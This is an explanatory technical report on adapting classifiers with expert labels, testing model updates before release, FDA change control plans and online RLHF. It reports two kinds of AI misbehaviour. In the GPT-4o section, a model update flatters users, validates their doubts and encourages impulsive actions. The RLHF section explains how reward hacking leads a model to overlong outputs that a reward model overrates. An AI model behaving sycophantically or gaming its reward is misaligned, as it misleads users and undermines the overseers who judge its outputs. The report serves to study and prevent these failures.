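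In the test that began with photographs, SimATTA used fewer than 300 labels and reached 75.4% accuracy on the sketches. It still recognised 98.8% of the photographs, down from 99.7% before adaptation. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, which has 200 classes, it took ten steps per batch and averaged 28.9% accuracy. Tent with ten steps fell to 0.54%, about the same as random guessing, although it had first trained on labels for 4,500 randomly chosen images. SimATTA can therefore take many steps without collapsing, but it needed 736 seconds per 10,000 images, compared with 69 for Tent with one step.

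These comparisons don't separate the benefit of replay from the benefit of well-chosen labels. Wang and Ding tested replay separately in *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* by adding a store of 300 labelled images to EATTA. On ImageNet-C, this lowered the error from 51.9% to 50.9% with three labels per batch, and from 59.0% to 57.1% with one label per five batches. On ImageNet-R, with one label per three batches, it raised the error from 53.0% to 53.5%. Replay usually helps, but it accounts for a small part of the difference between good and poor methods.

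Newer methods outperform SimATTA on ImageNet-C. With the same number of labels and the same store size, SimATTA had an error of 54.8% and EATTA 50.9%. If the model resets at each new corruption, SimATTA with three labels per batch has a higher error (54.1%) than ETA with none (52.0%). SimATTA remains competitive on some other shifts if labels are plentiful. Huzaifa and colleagues report that, with ResNet-50, its average error over ImageNet-R, ImageNet-K and ImageNet-A was 70.8%, compared with 70.9% for WISE-ATTA, which used a third as many labels. With a vision transformer, WISE-ATTA had the lower error, 56.6% compared with 58.2%.

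Replay makes it harder for a model to learn that an old answer has become wrong. If a regulator redefines "staff error", SimATTA's frozen model will keep adding confident examples of the old definition, and these may carry half the weight in training. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that confident mistakes can reinforce themselves, and suggest that experts could correct some of them. An operator who knows the date of the change could also delete the affected examples.

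### Averages and resets

Weight averaging uses a slow-moving copy of the model like the one in WISE-ATTA, but lets the copy make the predictions. If the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current model at each update, a bad update that the next label reverses hardly affects the predictions, but real improvements also take longer to reach them. At one update per 64 reports, the incident classifier is updated about 156 times a day. The copy would absorb 79% of a lasting change within a day at the 1% rate, or 14% at 0.1%. Averaging smooths out random errors but not errors that every update repeats, which is why the averaged teacher that Sójka and colleagues tested eventually failed.

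A reset removes both repeated errors and useful updates, but models that receive labels seem to depend on resets less. Resetting at each new corruption in ImageNet-C lowers the error by 4.9 points for ETA, which uses no labels, but by 1.7 for WISE-ATTA with one label per batch and 0.7 for SimATTA. A system that stores its expert labels can retrain the restored model on them. Without this retraining, a reset after a label's definition changes would bring back the old definition.

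### How long to train between rounds

When a model repeatedly labels a collection and then trains on it, its developers have to decide how long each round of training should last. Sanders, Henter and colleagues tested this on a model that generates speech in *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026). People had labelled a small part of the recordings for emotion or for which words the speaker stressed. The model labelled the rest, trained on everything, and then labelled the same recordings again, with no new human labels between rounds.

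Sanders and colleagues trained the model for 3, 10 or 50 epochs (passes through the data) per round. They scored the pseudo-labels by F1, which is 1 when the model finds every stressed word and marks no others. With human labels for 1% of the stress data, training for 50 epochs per round lowered the F1 score from about 0.45 to about 0.24. In every emotion test, 50 epochs eventually made the pseudo-labels worse than the first model's. Ten epochs gave the most consistently good results, although three sometimes did better in later rounds.

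A likely reason is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise wrong labels, here the model's own, only later. But after the same number of rounds, the 50-epoch model had also trained five times as long as the 10-epoch one, so the test doesn't show whether longer rounds or more total training caused the damage.

The benefit of self-training also depended on how much data people had labelled. For emotion, self-training did not help with 50 labelled recordings. With 1% of the data labelled, it raised the best score from about 0.33 to about 0.40, but with 20% labelled it again did not help.

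Sanders and colleagues then used a kind of reset that keeps the labels. They picked the round with the best pseudo-labels and trained a new model from scratch on them for 1,000 epochs. Listeners compared it with a model trained on pseudo-labels from a single round, and preferred the new model's stress in about 68% of comparisons with 1% of the data labelled and its emotion in about 63% with 5% labelled. Long training can evidently be safe when the model won't relabel its own data afterwards. But picking the best round requires a separate set of human labels, which an operator would have to budget for.

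### Late answers

If experts take 24 hours to return a label, the incident classifier processes about 156 batches in the meantime. Huzaifa and colleagues tested delays of this length, with labels for half the batches. The table shows WISE-ATTA's error.

| Delay in batches | ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R, vision transformer | ImageNet-K, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-K, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
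| 0 | 52.3% | 43.4% | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 67.9% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 71.9% |
| 150 | 54.6% | 62.9% | 65.8% | 92.2% |
| 200 | 54.6% | 70.5% | 66.2% | 93.0% |

With ResNet-50, late labels were less useful but could still help. On ImageNet-R, its error was 58.0% without labels and 54.6% with labels that arrived 200 batches late. With the vision transformer, late labels became harmful. On ImageNet-K, its error was 66.8% without labels and already slightly higher with labels that arrived 50 batches late.

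A sketch of a dog still shows a dog 150 batches later, so the delay didn't make the labels wrong. A model that never received a label did much better, so most of the damage must have come from training on the late labels rather than from waiting for them. Huzaifa and colleagues attribute this to how much the model has changed since the query. WISE-ATTA chooses an image because the model's prediction on it is changing, which may no longer be true when the label arrives.

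It is unclear why the vision transformer is affected so much more. One possible reason is that ResNet-50 re-estimates its normalisation statistics from each batch, which may cancel part of the drift, while the vision transformer normalises each image separately. However, CoTTA, which uses no labels, had an error of 98.2% with the vision transformer on ImageNet-K, compared with 73.0% with a version of ResNet-50 that also normalises images separately. This suggests that normalisation isn't the whole explanation and that the vision transformer may be close to instability on this dataset. Huzaifa and colleagues used the same learning rate for both networks, so repeating the delay test with a lower rate for the vision transformer would help check this.

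The harm from delayed labels also depends on which inputs are chosen for labeling. At a delay of 50 batches, the vision transformer's error on ImageNet-K was 81.3% with EATTA's choice of image and 68.4% with WISE-ATTA's, both with evenly spaced queries. WISE-ATTA's pacing helped at short delays, but at 150 batches it raised the error to 92.2%, compared with 89.3% for even spacing. This pacing tends to request more labels early, when the model may be changing fastest, which could explain why the labels are less useful after a long delay.

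Huzaifa and colleagues suggest giving older labels less weight, allowing for the delay when choosing batches, and predicting what the model will need when the answer arrives. They didn't test these ideas. A delay-aware rule for the incident classifier could work as follows:

1. When it sends a query, it stores the report and the prediction, and counts the label as spent. It doesn't query similar reports while it waits.
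2. When the label arrives, it compares the label with the stored prediction if the query was a spot check.
3. It runs the report through the current model. If the model now gives the right answer, it makes no update.
4. Otherwise, it reduces the size of the update according to how far the model has moved. A simple version halves the weight for every 50 batches of delay, so that a label 150 batches late has an eighth of the normal weight.
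5. It trains on the label together with stored examples.

It is simpler to leave the model unchanged until the answers arrive and then update it once a day. The labels then apply to the same version of the model that made the queries, however long the experts took. Skipping updates caused only a small loss in WISE-ATTA, which suggests that daily updates might do little harm, but that experiment had no delays. Updating daily would also leave the classifier unable to adapt to a new machine until the next day.

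### Repeat labels, new labels and tired experts

The tests of SimATTA, EATTA and WISE-ATTA used the benchmarks' own labels in place of experts. People make more mistakes than those labels contain, and they don't always agree. Suppose each incident expert is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and there are only two categories. The table shows what you can get from 100 readings.

| Use of 100 readings | Reports labelled | Right labels | Wrong labels |
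|---|---|---|---|
| One reading per report | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Three readings per report, majority decides | 33 | 32 | 1 |
| Two readings, and a third if they differ | 46 | 45 | 1 |

For training, labelling new reports is better unless one wrong label does more harm than about five right ones do good. If the experts are wrong 30% of the time, the threshold falls to about two right labels.

Repeating only the labels that contradict a confident prediction is more efficient. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 2% of its confident predictions and experts check 100 of them. They will correctly contradict about two and mistakenly contradict about ten. Those ten labels would also cause some of the largest updates, because the gap between prediction and label is wide. A second reading of the 12 disputed reports would confirm only about one of the mistaken labels. On doubtful reports, where the classifier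 is wrong 40% of the time, only one contradiction in seven is the expert's mistake, so a second reading is less useful.

Expert mistakes also distort spot checks. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time and the experts 10%, they will disagree on 14% of reports. An operator who knows the experts' error rate can recover the classifier's by calculating (0.14 − 0.10)/(1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.05. The operator can estimate the experts' rate by having two of them read the same reports, since two experts who are each wrong 10% of the time will disagree on 18% of reports.

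All this assumes that every report has one right answer. When experts disagree because a report is ambiguous, asking more experts won't settle the disagreement. If two of three experts choose equipment fault, the system could train towards a probability of 2/3 for that label instead of 1, which also keeps the update smaller.

Experts could make more mistakes as they tire, particularly if they see only difficult reports. Suppose they read 100 doubtful reports, 40 of which the classifier has wrong. If the experts are wrong 20% of the time, they fix 32 of the classifier's mistakes and introduce 12 new ones, a net gain of 20. If fatigue raises their error rate to 30%, they fix 28 and introduce 18, a net gain of 10. An operator could detect fatigue by mixing in reports with known answers and tracking the experts' accuracy on them through the day. Random spot checks would also make the work more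 varied.

### When a yes or no is enough

Yes-or-no questions take less effort to answer, but they have to show the model's prediction, which might encourage a tired expert to agree with it. Lee and colleagues reversed some of the answers BiTTA received and found that it stayed more accurate than SimATTA under labelling errors. They attribute this to the many unlabelled images that BiTTA also trains on. They also tried replacing SimATTA's human labels with labels from GPT-4o, which misclassified 40% of the images on average, and SimATTA's accuracy dropped considerably.

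BiTTA's results also show that training on a few answers alone can make a model much less accurate. On CIFAR10-C, with three answers per batch of 64 images, BiTTA reached 87.2% accuracy. It reached 82.6% without the answers and 58.9% with the answers alone. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics, without any training, gives 78.4%. Training on the answers alone therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points, and the unlabelled images seem to have kept the model stable.

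BiTTA also uses a form of replay, storing up to 64 confirmed and 64 rejected predictions and training on them again with each batch. Replay may be why its accuracy fell little when answers came late or were missing for some batches. However, Lee and colleagues ran that test on a ResNet, and delay also had little effect on this kind of network in WISE-ATTA's tests.

The value of a yes-or-no answer seems to depend on the number of classes. The next table compares the accuracy of BiTTA with three such answers per batch and SimATTA with three full labels per batch.

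| Benchmark | Classes | Best label-free method | BiTTA | SimATTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 10 | 81.7% | 87.2% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR100-C | 100 | 60.7% | 62.5% | 55.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 200 | 39.7% | 40.9% | 33.3% |

BiTTA's lead over the best label-free method shrinks from 5.5 points to 1.2 as the number of classes grows. A "no" rules out only one class, and a model that is often wrong gets more "no" answers. Adding three random yes-or-no answers per batch to Tent also helped less with more classes, raising accuracy from 53.4% to 80.5% with ten classes but only from 18.6% to 20.9% with 100. With three categories of incident report, a "no" leaves two possibilities, so yes-or-no answers would lose less information there than on any of these benchmarks.

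## Testing an update before it is deployed

Low learning rates, replay and resets limit the damage from a bad update, but a system that applies every update straight away will still put some bad ones into use. The alternative is to leave the old version running, apply the update to a copy, and use some labels to test which version is better. If the copy is worse, it is never deployed.

### Why only disagreements matter

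Suppose the current incident classifier gets 10% of reports wrong and a candidate gets 9% wrong, though nobody knows these figures yet. Both versions choose the same category for 9,600 of the day's 10,000 reports. Labeling one of these doesn't help anyone choose between the versions, because both are right or both are wrong. On the other 400 reports, the candidate is right 220 times, the current version 120 times, and neither 60 times. The candidate's lead of 100 reports comes entirely from these 400.

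The table shows how many labels it takes to reduce the chance of picking the worse version to about 2.5%.

| Reports that the experts label | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| A separate random sample for each version | about 13,200 |
| One random sample that tests both versions | about 1,300 |
| Random reports on which the versions disagree | about 50 |

If the two versions are tested on separate samples, one may get easier reports. Testing both on the same reports removes that difference, and skipping the reports on which they agree saves most of the remaining labels. Finding the disagreements takes no expert time, because the system can run both versions on every report. At 100 labels a day, the comparison then takes half a day instead of more than four months. Halving the better version's lead would roughly quadruple the number of labels needed to confirm it.

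The comparison doesn't measure how often either version is wrong, so spot checks are still necessary. If both versions make the "coupling alarm" mistake, they agree on those reports, so the experts never see them.

### PORTAL

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, extend the idea to several candidates and a new choice for every batch. Their method, PORTAL, dates from October 2026. In most of their tests on image classifiers, the candidates involve no training. One re-estimates the normalisation statistics from the current batch, as Tent does in its first step. Another averages the predictions for an image and its mirror image, and a third does both. The unchanged model is always in the running too. For each batch, PORTAL does the following:

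1. It sets aside some images for possible queries. The choice of candidate will apply to the rest.
2. Every candidate predicts a class for every image. These predictions are final before any label arrives, so no candidate can learn from a label that is about to score it.
3. It groups the images by their combination of predictions. One group might contain every image that the unchanged model calls a dog and the adapted one calls a horse.
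4. An expert labels an image, and PORTAL updates its estimate of how common each class is in that group. This one label changes the estimated accuracy of every candidate.
5. It checks whether another label is worthwhile. If so, it queries the group where a label should improve the choice most.
6. When it stops, it uses the leading candidate's predictions for the rest of the batch.

A candidate's estimated accuracy is

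w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

where w is a group's share of the images that the choice applies to, and q is the estimated probability that the candidate's answer for that group is right. Because each group counts by its share, PORTAL can take more labels from one group without giving it too much influence.

PORTAL stops asking for labels once no other version can overtake the leading one. Suppose all the disagreements fall into one group, six labels have favoured the old version, two have favoured the candidate, and the budget allows three more. Even if all three favoured the candidate, it would lose six to five.

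PORTAL also stops when the possible gain is smaller than the price of a label. If d is the leader's estimated lead over a rival and s is the standard deviation of that estimate, then further labels can raise the expected accuracy by at most

(√(d² + s²) − d) / 2

summed over all rivals. With one rival, a lead of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the limit is 0.25 points. For a batch of 64 incident reports, that is 0.16 of a report, or €1.60 at the earlier price of €10 per misfiled report. A label costs €4, so PORTAL would stop. If the same choice applied to a whole day's 10,000 reports, the limit would be €250 and PORTAL would continue.

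In practice, the first stopping rule accounted for the savings in labels. In a test on the PACS images, PORTAL used 140 labels and reached 59.35% accuracy. A variant that continued until confidence in its choice was high used 393 labels and reached 59.39%. Removing the price rule changed nothing at the label price Zhang and colleagues used.

### What the choice gained and lost

Re-estimating the normalisation statistics works well on PACS when a batch contains many classes. When the images arrive grouped by class, a batch may be almost all dogs. Its average then reflects dogs rather than the style of the pictures, and normalising can remove the features that identify them. With the images in this order, re-estimating and mirroring together gave 22.58% accuracy, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged model. PORTAL reached 51.28%, only 0.4 points above the unchanged model, so its main benefit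 was avoiding the 28-point loss.

Some of the other tests used a simpler rule, which adopts the candidate for a batch only if it makes fewer mistakes than the current model on the queried images. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with keeping the current model throughout. The ImageNet-C test used a version of the rule that requests labels one at a time.

| Images | Always adopting the candidate | Adopting it when the labels favour it |
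|---|---|---|
| VLCS | −11.26 points | −0.35 points |
| PACS | −5.80 | +2.26 |
| ImageNet-C | +1.41 | +0.59 |

Testing an update before deploying it protects against bad updates, but it also rejects some good ones. On PACS, a candidate update that was harmful on average became useful because the labels were used to identify the batches it suited. The gain was 1.79 points, excluding the queried images. On VLCS, the rule avoided 97% of the loss but still did slightly worse than never changing the model, and it used labels. On ImageNet-C, where the candidate was good, the rule gave up more than half of the possible gain.

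On CIFAR-10-C, PORTAL was about as accurate as a rule that always queried the images with the most different predictions (79.26% and 79.20%), but it used 612 labels instead of 7,065. Re-estimating and mirroring on every batch reached 79.65% without any labels, so an operator who already knew that this was the best choice would not have needed PORTAL. But this is hard to know in advance, since the same choice performed very badly on PACS when images arrived by class.

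PORTAL also needs labels quickly, because experts have to label part of a batch before the system can release predictions for the rest. If the labels arrive the next morning, the system can only use today's comparison to choose tomorrow's version. That is reasonable if the candidate is a lasting improvement, but useless if it suits only today's batch.

### More labels can make a wrong choice more certain

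In the example at the start of this section, the experts label randomly chosen disagreements. Suppose the operator instead asks them to label the disagreements on which the candidate is least confident. On these, the old version might be right 55% of the time and the candidate 30%, even though the proportions are reversed across all disagreements.

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy that such a comparison can be expected to lose:

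expected loss = Δ × Φ(−√m × (Δ + b) / σ)

Here Δ is the better version's true advantage, b is the bias from the choice of queries, m is the number of labels, and σ is the standard deviation of a single comparison. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and in this formula it gives the chance of choosing the worse version. Among the disagreements in the example, Δ is 0.25, b is −0.5 and σ is 0.89.

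| Labels | Chance of choosing the worse version, random queries | Chance of choosing the worse version, biased queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 81% |
| 25 | 8% | 92% |
| 50 | 2% | 98% |

If the queries are biased, tossing a coin would be a better way to choose between versions than asking the experts, and every extra label makes the choice less reliable. Using labels chosen for training to compare versions is therefore risky, unless the operator applies the same inverse-probability weights as for spot checks.

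### Refreshing old evidence and reusing labels

PORTAL can carry its counts over from earlier batches, which saves labels as long as the relation between predictions and correct answers stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested a sudden reversal of that relation in which the predictions looked the same as before, as they would if a regulator redefined a category. PORTAL's old counts still favoured the earlier choice so strongly that it requested no labels. Its accuracy late in the stream was 22.54%, compared with 72.21% without the reversal. Gradually discounting old counts raised accuracy after the reversal to 67.66%.

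They therefore reserved some labels for periodic checks and had the system request more after a surprising answer. They wanted the system to return to the best candidate within ten batches in at least 90% of streams. With at most 120 labels, it did so in 92% of streams after an abrupt change and 80% after a gradual one. On harder streams with 300 hidden groups of inputs and repeated changes, it did so in 64% to 80% of them with 100 labels and 89% to 93% with 160. All the streams were synthetic, so the label counts don't transfer to other settings, but a system that never checks its old evidence is clearly unsafe.

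After using a label to score the candidates, the system can also train on it. In another test on PACS, the system used each label first to help choose among the current predictions, then to help train a correction to the classifier's scores. The corrected classifier became a candidate for the next batch. With 393 labels per stream, of which about 71 had also guided the choice, accuracy was 72.64%, compared with 59.68% for the best fixed rule. Always using the trained candidate would have given 73.03%, so most of the benefit came from training. But a poor selection rule can waste that benefit. When Zhang and colleagues chose between candidates by counting mistakes on randomly queried images, accuracy was only 65.91%, although the trained candidate was just as good.

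A candidate update can also improve accuracy on one batch and reduce it on the next. In a paired experiment, keeping an update raised accuracy by 0.23 points on the current batch but lowered it by 0.20 points on the next.

### HILTTA

HILTTA, one of the earlier methods that EATTA competes with, uses labels to choose a setting for the update. Li, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation*, developed it because label-free methods depend heavily on such settings. On ImageNet-C, Tent's error ranged from 62.96% with the best of seven settings to 95.23% with the worst, while the unadapted model's was 82.02%. For each batch, HILTTA does the following:

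1. The current model makes its predictions.
2. Experts label about 3% of the images, or two in a batch of 64. HILTTA picks images that have small margins and differ from one another.
3. It makes seven copies of the model and updates each without labels, using a different setting.
4. It scores each copy by its loss on the labelled images and by how far its predictions there have moved from those of the frozen original model. It rescales both measures to run from 0 to 1, adds them, and averages the total with earlier batches.
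5. It keeps the copy with the lowest score and trains it on the labels.

Suppose three copies have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, and distances from the original of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. If we rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1 and add the two, the totals are 1, 0.55 and 1. HILTTA would keep the second copy, although the first fits the labels better.

The next table shows why it needs the distance.

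| Way of choosing the setting for Tent | Error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Average over all seven settings | 73.13% |
| Lowest loss on the labels | 90.52% |
| Loss and distance from the original | 65.95% |
| The same, averaged over batches | 62.61% |
| The same, plus training on the labels | 58.35% |

Choosing by the labels alone was worse than leaving the model unadapted. Having only two labels was only part of the problem. When Li and colleagues used every label in the stream to pick the most accurate copy, the error was 60.75%, still higher than HILTTA's. The best copy for the current batch can be a bad starting point for later ones, and staying close to the original model limits that risk.

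HILTTA differs from PORTAL in two ways. It requests labels at a fixed rate, even when the choice is already clear, and it chooses only among updated copies of the model, so it can't reject every update. Zhang and colleagues compared PORTAL with their own adaptation of HILTTA, then gave both more candidate copies to choose from. This raised the adapted version's error by 14.32 points and lowered PORTAL's by 1.24. The result may not hold for Li and colleagues' original HILTTA.

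### How acceptable updates add up to a decline

An operator may accept a candidate that is slightly worse than the current version, for instance because it is faster or the difference is too small to measure. If each new version only has to be nearly as good as the one before it, quality can fall a long way over many updates even though each update passes its test. Researchers who compare new drugs with existing ones call this bio-creep.

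*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies how to test updates to diagnostic software before they are deployed. It measures sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 points and at least one rises.

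In one simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures switching places at each update. If both measures started at 90%, both would be at 88.75% after two updates.

| Updates | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.00% | 90.00% |
| 1 | 87.50% | 91.25% |
| 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| 8 | 85.00% | 85.00% |
| 16 | 80.00% | 80.00% |

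Each version is acceptable compared with the one before it, but the second version is already worse than the original on both measures. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version consistently allowed this decline.

Comparing an update only with the original version is also unsafe, because software that has improved to 95% could fall back to 90% and still pass. In a simulation where the proposed versions alternately got better and worse, this policy performed about as badly as approving every version.

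Feng and colleagues instead require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They also account for the number of tests, because if a manufacturer submits 20 harmful updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, one will pass on average. Their aACP-BAC rule limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. A limit of 0.2 over 15 updates, for example, allows each test an error rate of a little over 1%. Every test uses data collected after the manufacturer proposed the update, so the update can't have been trained on it. A second rule, aACP-BABR, allows more lenient tests after the software has shown real improvement.

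Both rules prevented the decline in the first simulation, but they also make good updates harder to approve. When the proposals alternately got better and worse, comparing each one only with the last version gave the best average performance. The guarantees also depend on the patient population staying much the same. If the better of two versions keeps changing, earlier comparisons are a poor guide to which will be better in the next month.

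Small losses that tests miss add up faster when a model is updated often. A model updated every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, goes through about 1,750 versions a year. If each version lost 0.01 points, no practical test would detect the individual losses, but they would add up to 17.5 points over the year. Comparing the current version with one from several months earlier would reveal the decline. Such comparisons need not require many extra labels, because the same label can be used to score every stored version, as in PORTAL.

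### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For software that keeps learning, this could mean a new application for every update. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without applying again for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

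The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissued that August. It recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The December 2024 edition sets out the details:

- The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, and states how often they will happen and whether software will make them automatically.
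- It keeps test data separate from training data and fixes the pass criteria in advance.
- It tests each new version against both the original device and the last modified version.
- If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't release the update.
- It assesses the combined effect of all the changes as well as each one separately.
- It tells users what has changed and describes how it will monitor the device in use.

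The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers can propose other approaches. But departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can have such devices seized or seek an injunction.

If the plan used Feng and colleagues' definition of acceptable, testing each update against both the original and the previous version would stop the decline in the table above at the second update. But software that had improved from 90% to 95% could still fall back to 90% in small steps, passing both comparisons each time, unless the plan set stricter criteria.

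The FDA will consider plans for automatic and even continuous updates, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. Testing would still limit how often a model could update. If each comparison took 50 labels, the incident experts' 100 labels a day would allow two updates a day, with no labels left for training or spot checks.

Other regulators may also adopt such plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for doing so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI.

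### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's tests.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including those about behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and weren't explicitly checking for sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy either.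 OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and release the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately couldn't reveal this, which supports the FDA's advice to assess the combined effect.

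A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped either. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the training and the test both rewarded the same fault. In the formula above, the bias b favoured the worse version, so adding users would only have made the wrong choice more certain. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the old version available, but everyone who used the updated model in the meantime had in effect been testing it.

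Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing by experts. In its first post on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it was changing how it used feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI gave no rule for how many testers have to object, or how strongly, so blocking a release still depends on judgment.

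## Asking for human preferences while a language model is trained

Many requests to a language model have no single correct answer that an expert could supply as a label. Suppose the organisation also has a language model that summarises incident reports for its managers. Nobody could write down the one right summary, but a manager who reads two of them can usually say which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on such choices. Its online form repeats these steps:

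1. The language model writes several answers to the same request.
2. A person compares two of them and picks the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, gives every answer a score and learns to predict which answer people will pick.
4. The language model trains to write answers with higher scores, and the updated version writes the next answers.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the offline form as training with only a fixed set of comparisons that developers collected beforehand.

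### From choices to scores

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and people should pick A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change these percentages, so we can learn only the differences between scores from people's choices, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

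Training changes the gap in proportion to how surprising the choice was. In the first example, if a manager picks A, training pushes towards A with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the manager picks B, it pushes towards B with a strength of 0.73.

### Why the reward model goes out of date

Suppose the first summaries were 50 to 150 words long, and managers preferred the longer ones because the shorter ones left out the cause of the incident. The reward model might learn to add 0.01 to the score for every extra word. The language model then trains on these scores and starts writing 600-word summaries. Managers have never seen summaries that long, but the reward model scores them 4.5 higher than 150-word ones and predicts that managers will prefer them 99% of the time.

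The reward model hasn't changed, but the language model now writes answers unlike the ones the reward model was trained to compare. Training also steers the language model towards answers the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking.

Fresh comparisons correct a reward model that scores long summaries too highly. The first time a manager prefers a 150-word summary to a 600-word one, that comparison pushes the reward model with a strength of 0.99. But this works only if a manager sees the long summaries soon after the language model begins to write them.

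A penalty limits the damage in the meantime. The language model maximises

average score − β × distance from a reference model

where the reference is usually the model before RLHF, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the two models' answers differ. At the optimum, the odds of one answer against another equal their odds under the reference model multiplied by e^(score gap/β). If the reference model chooses a particular 600-word summary 1% of the time and a 150-word one otherwise, a gap of 4.5 raises the long summary's share to 48% at β = 1, but only to 4% at β = 3. The penalty suppresses good changes just as strongly, so a high β also protects the reference model's faults.

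### Updating after every batch

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of keeping the reward model up to date. They trained Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 requests with one comparison each. The offline version used only comparisons between responses from the original model. A periodic version retrained the language model and the reward model from their starting points after every 25,600 comparisons, using all the data so far. The online version updated both models after every 64 comparisons.

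Performance under online methods was known to improve for a while and then fall sharply. In this kind of training, each answer gets a signal of p − ½, where p is the predicted probability that it beats the other answer. With p = 0.73, the better answer gets +0.23 and the worse one −0.23. Asghari and colleagues prevented the fall by adding a small constant to every signal. A constant of 0.05 would make these signals +0.28 and −0.18. This may help because making an answer less likely doesn't teach the model what to write instead. A constant above 0.23 would reward even the worse answer, much as pseudo-labels reward whatever the model already does.

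Their penalty also differs from the usual one because it measures distance from a slow-moving average of the model's past versions. This limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually move, so over a long run only new comparisons keep it from drifting.

The best version also chose which answers to compare, using the rule described below. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the offline version trained on 200,000. The query rule accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction, which comes from all the changes together, including the online updates and the added constant. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons. This projection extends the offline curve to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as they collected, so the tenfold figure is much better supported.

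### Querying where the reward model is unsure

In the 2017 work that popularised RLHF, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the comparisons on which those models disagreed most. They reported that this query rule made performance worse on some tasks, as Cercola, Capretti and Formentin recall in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025).

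Asghari and colleagues use a version of this idea that takes less compute. One large network reads the answer, and 100 small networks attached to it each produce a score. The language model writes 16 answers to each request, and the system asks for a preference between the two answers whose predicted probability of winning has the highest variance across the small networks. High variance means that the networks disagree, as in a committee of classifiers. For a request to classify the sentiment of a comment, the system selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the reward model would have learned almost nothing from comparing them.

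Cercola and colleagues replace the group of networks with a Bayesian estimate called a Laplace approximation. They train one reward model, then measure how sharply its loss rises when the roughly 512 parameters of its last layer move away from their fitted values. If the loss hardly rises when a parameter moves, many values of that parameter would fit the choices about equally well, so scores that depend on it are uncertain.

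The query rule first draws a plausible set of scores and takes the highest-scoring answer. It then picks a second answer to compare with it. Raising the setting α from 0 to 1 shifts this choice from the answer that makes the comparison most uncertain to another strong answer. The table gives the share of test comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly.

| Comparisons used for training | Random pairs | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
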